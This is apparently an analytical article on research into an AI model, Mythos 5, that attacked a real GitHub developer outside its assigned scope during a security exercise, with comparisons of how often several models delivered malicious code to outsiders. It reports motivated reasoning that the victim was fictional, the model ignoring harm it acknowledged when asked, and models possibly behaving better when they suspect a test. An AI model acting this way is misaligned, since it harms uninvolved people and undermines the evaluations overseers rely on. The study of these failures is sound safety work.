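Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 had very little evidence that the GitHub project was part of the exercise. In their replays, its most common argument, given in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which supposedly showed that the developer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use Claude have such files too. In 21% of answers, it pointed out that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching GitHub for words connected with that theme, so any project it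 found would have matched.

Other arguments were circular. At 34%, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so the developer must be part of it. This follows only if attacking the developer is the solution. In a few answers, it cited its own posts on the project's page as evidence that the scenario was staged.

All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which they take as a sign of motivated reasoning. This is good evidence, but a little weaker than it looks, because the developer was real and a reader looking for bad arguments is less likely to notice one that reaches the right answer. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, which is harder to explain away.

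The condensed summary of the agent's history also passed on the belief, because it used words such as "persona" and "sim". A model reading it would see the developer described as fictional before seeing any evidence. When Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones, Mythos 5 still attacked, so the wording can't have been the only cause.

### Asking the model and watching what it does

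AISI found in October that plain statements about the target did not reduce the attacks. It tested this in replays with an edited summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue for up to 50 simulated turns.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25.

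Information about the victim had no visible effect, while an order had a large one. If the false belief had kept the attack going, correcting it should have worked at least as well as the order. The model may have been more likely to continue because the attack was already under way, and preparing for an attack counted as continuing. Neither point explains why the model could state the harm correctly when asked but ignore it when acting.

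Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 learned in training to judge such cases well in conversation, but that this skill carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. A simpler possibility is that the question made the model consider something it otherwise wouldn't have. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

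Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Better training or better detection of tests?

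The researchers then built 100 simulated security exercises in which a model, after several failed attempts at its assigned target, could attack an outside software project instead. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were made up, and the main reason it gave when it held back.

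| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called its tool results fabricated | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
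| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports two possible explanations, and both could be right. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test.

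AISI's doubt rests on the finding that the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that a newer model never attacks when it spots the test, and otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. If it spots a share $a$ of the tests, it attacks in

$$0.60\times(1-a)$$

of its runs. To get down to Opus 5's 1%, it would have to spot about 98% of the tests, and to get down to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, 99.5%. Detection alone would therefore have to be almost perfect. That isn't impossible, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, but a combination of better training and more suspicion would explain the results with less of either.

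Mythos 5's biased reasoning decreased when Anthropic resumed the model's training with more tasks that rewarded respecting boundaries, which is separate evidence for the effect of training. But Anthropic measured this decrease in simulated scenarios too, so the same doubt applies.

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it ran into practical obstacles that a more capable model may overcome. The rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with this explanation.

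A model may suspect that its surroundings are fake or that someone is testing its behaviour, and these suspicions can bias a test in opposite directions. If the model thinks its victims are imaginary, it may attack more freely than it would in real use, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it thinks an examiner is watching. GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high because it suspected its surroundings were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their comparisons based on the July incident because it recognised simulations so often.

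The other models mostly made the opposite error. They usually asked whether GitHub and similar services were simulated, but they more often said the services were real. Mythos 5 had decided in July that real people were imaginary, yet in one run it reasoned that it must be talking to the real GitHub because no exercise could have GitHub's genuine security certificate. Another language model was making up everything Mythos 5 saw.

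The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output calls the situation a simulation. That seems right, since models also produce such statements in real situations, and nobody can count on them being true when it matters. The advice leaves open how to interpret good behaviour by a model that treats the situation as a likely test.

If records of real use show that newer models also keep within their limits in ordinary work, where they have less reason to suspect a test, better training becomes the more likely explanation. Testers could also extend AISI's matched-task method to security work. They would take real jobs in which the permitted scope was easy to overstep, recreate them in a simulation, and check whether the models can tell the copies from the originals before using the copies as tests. The models that guessed at near-chance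 rates date from 2025, so newer ones would need to be checked again.
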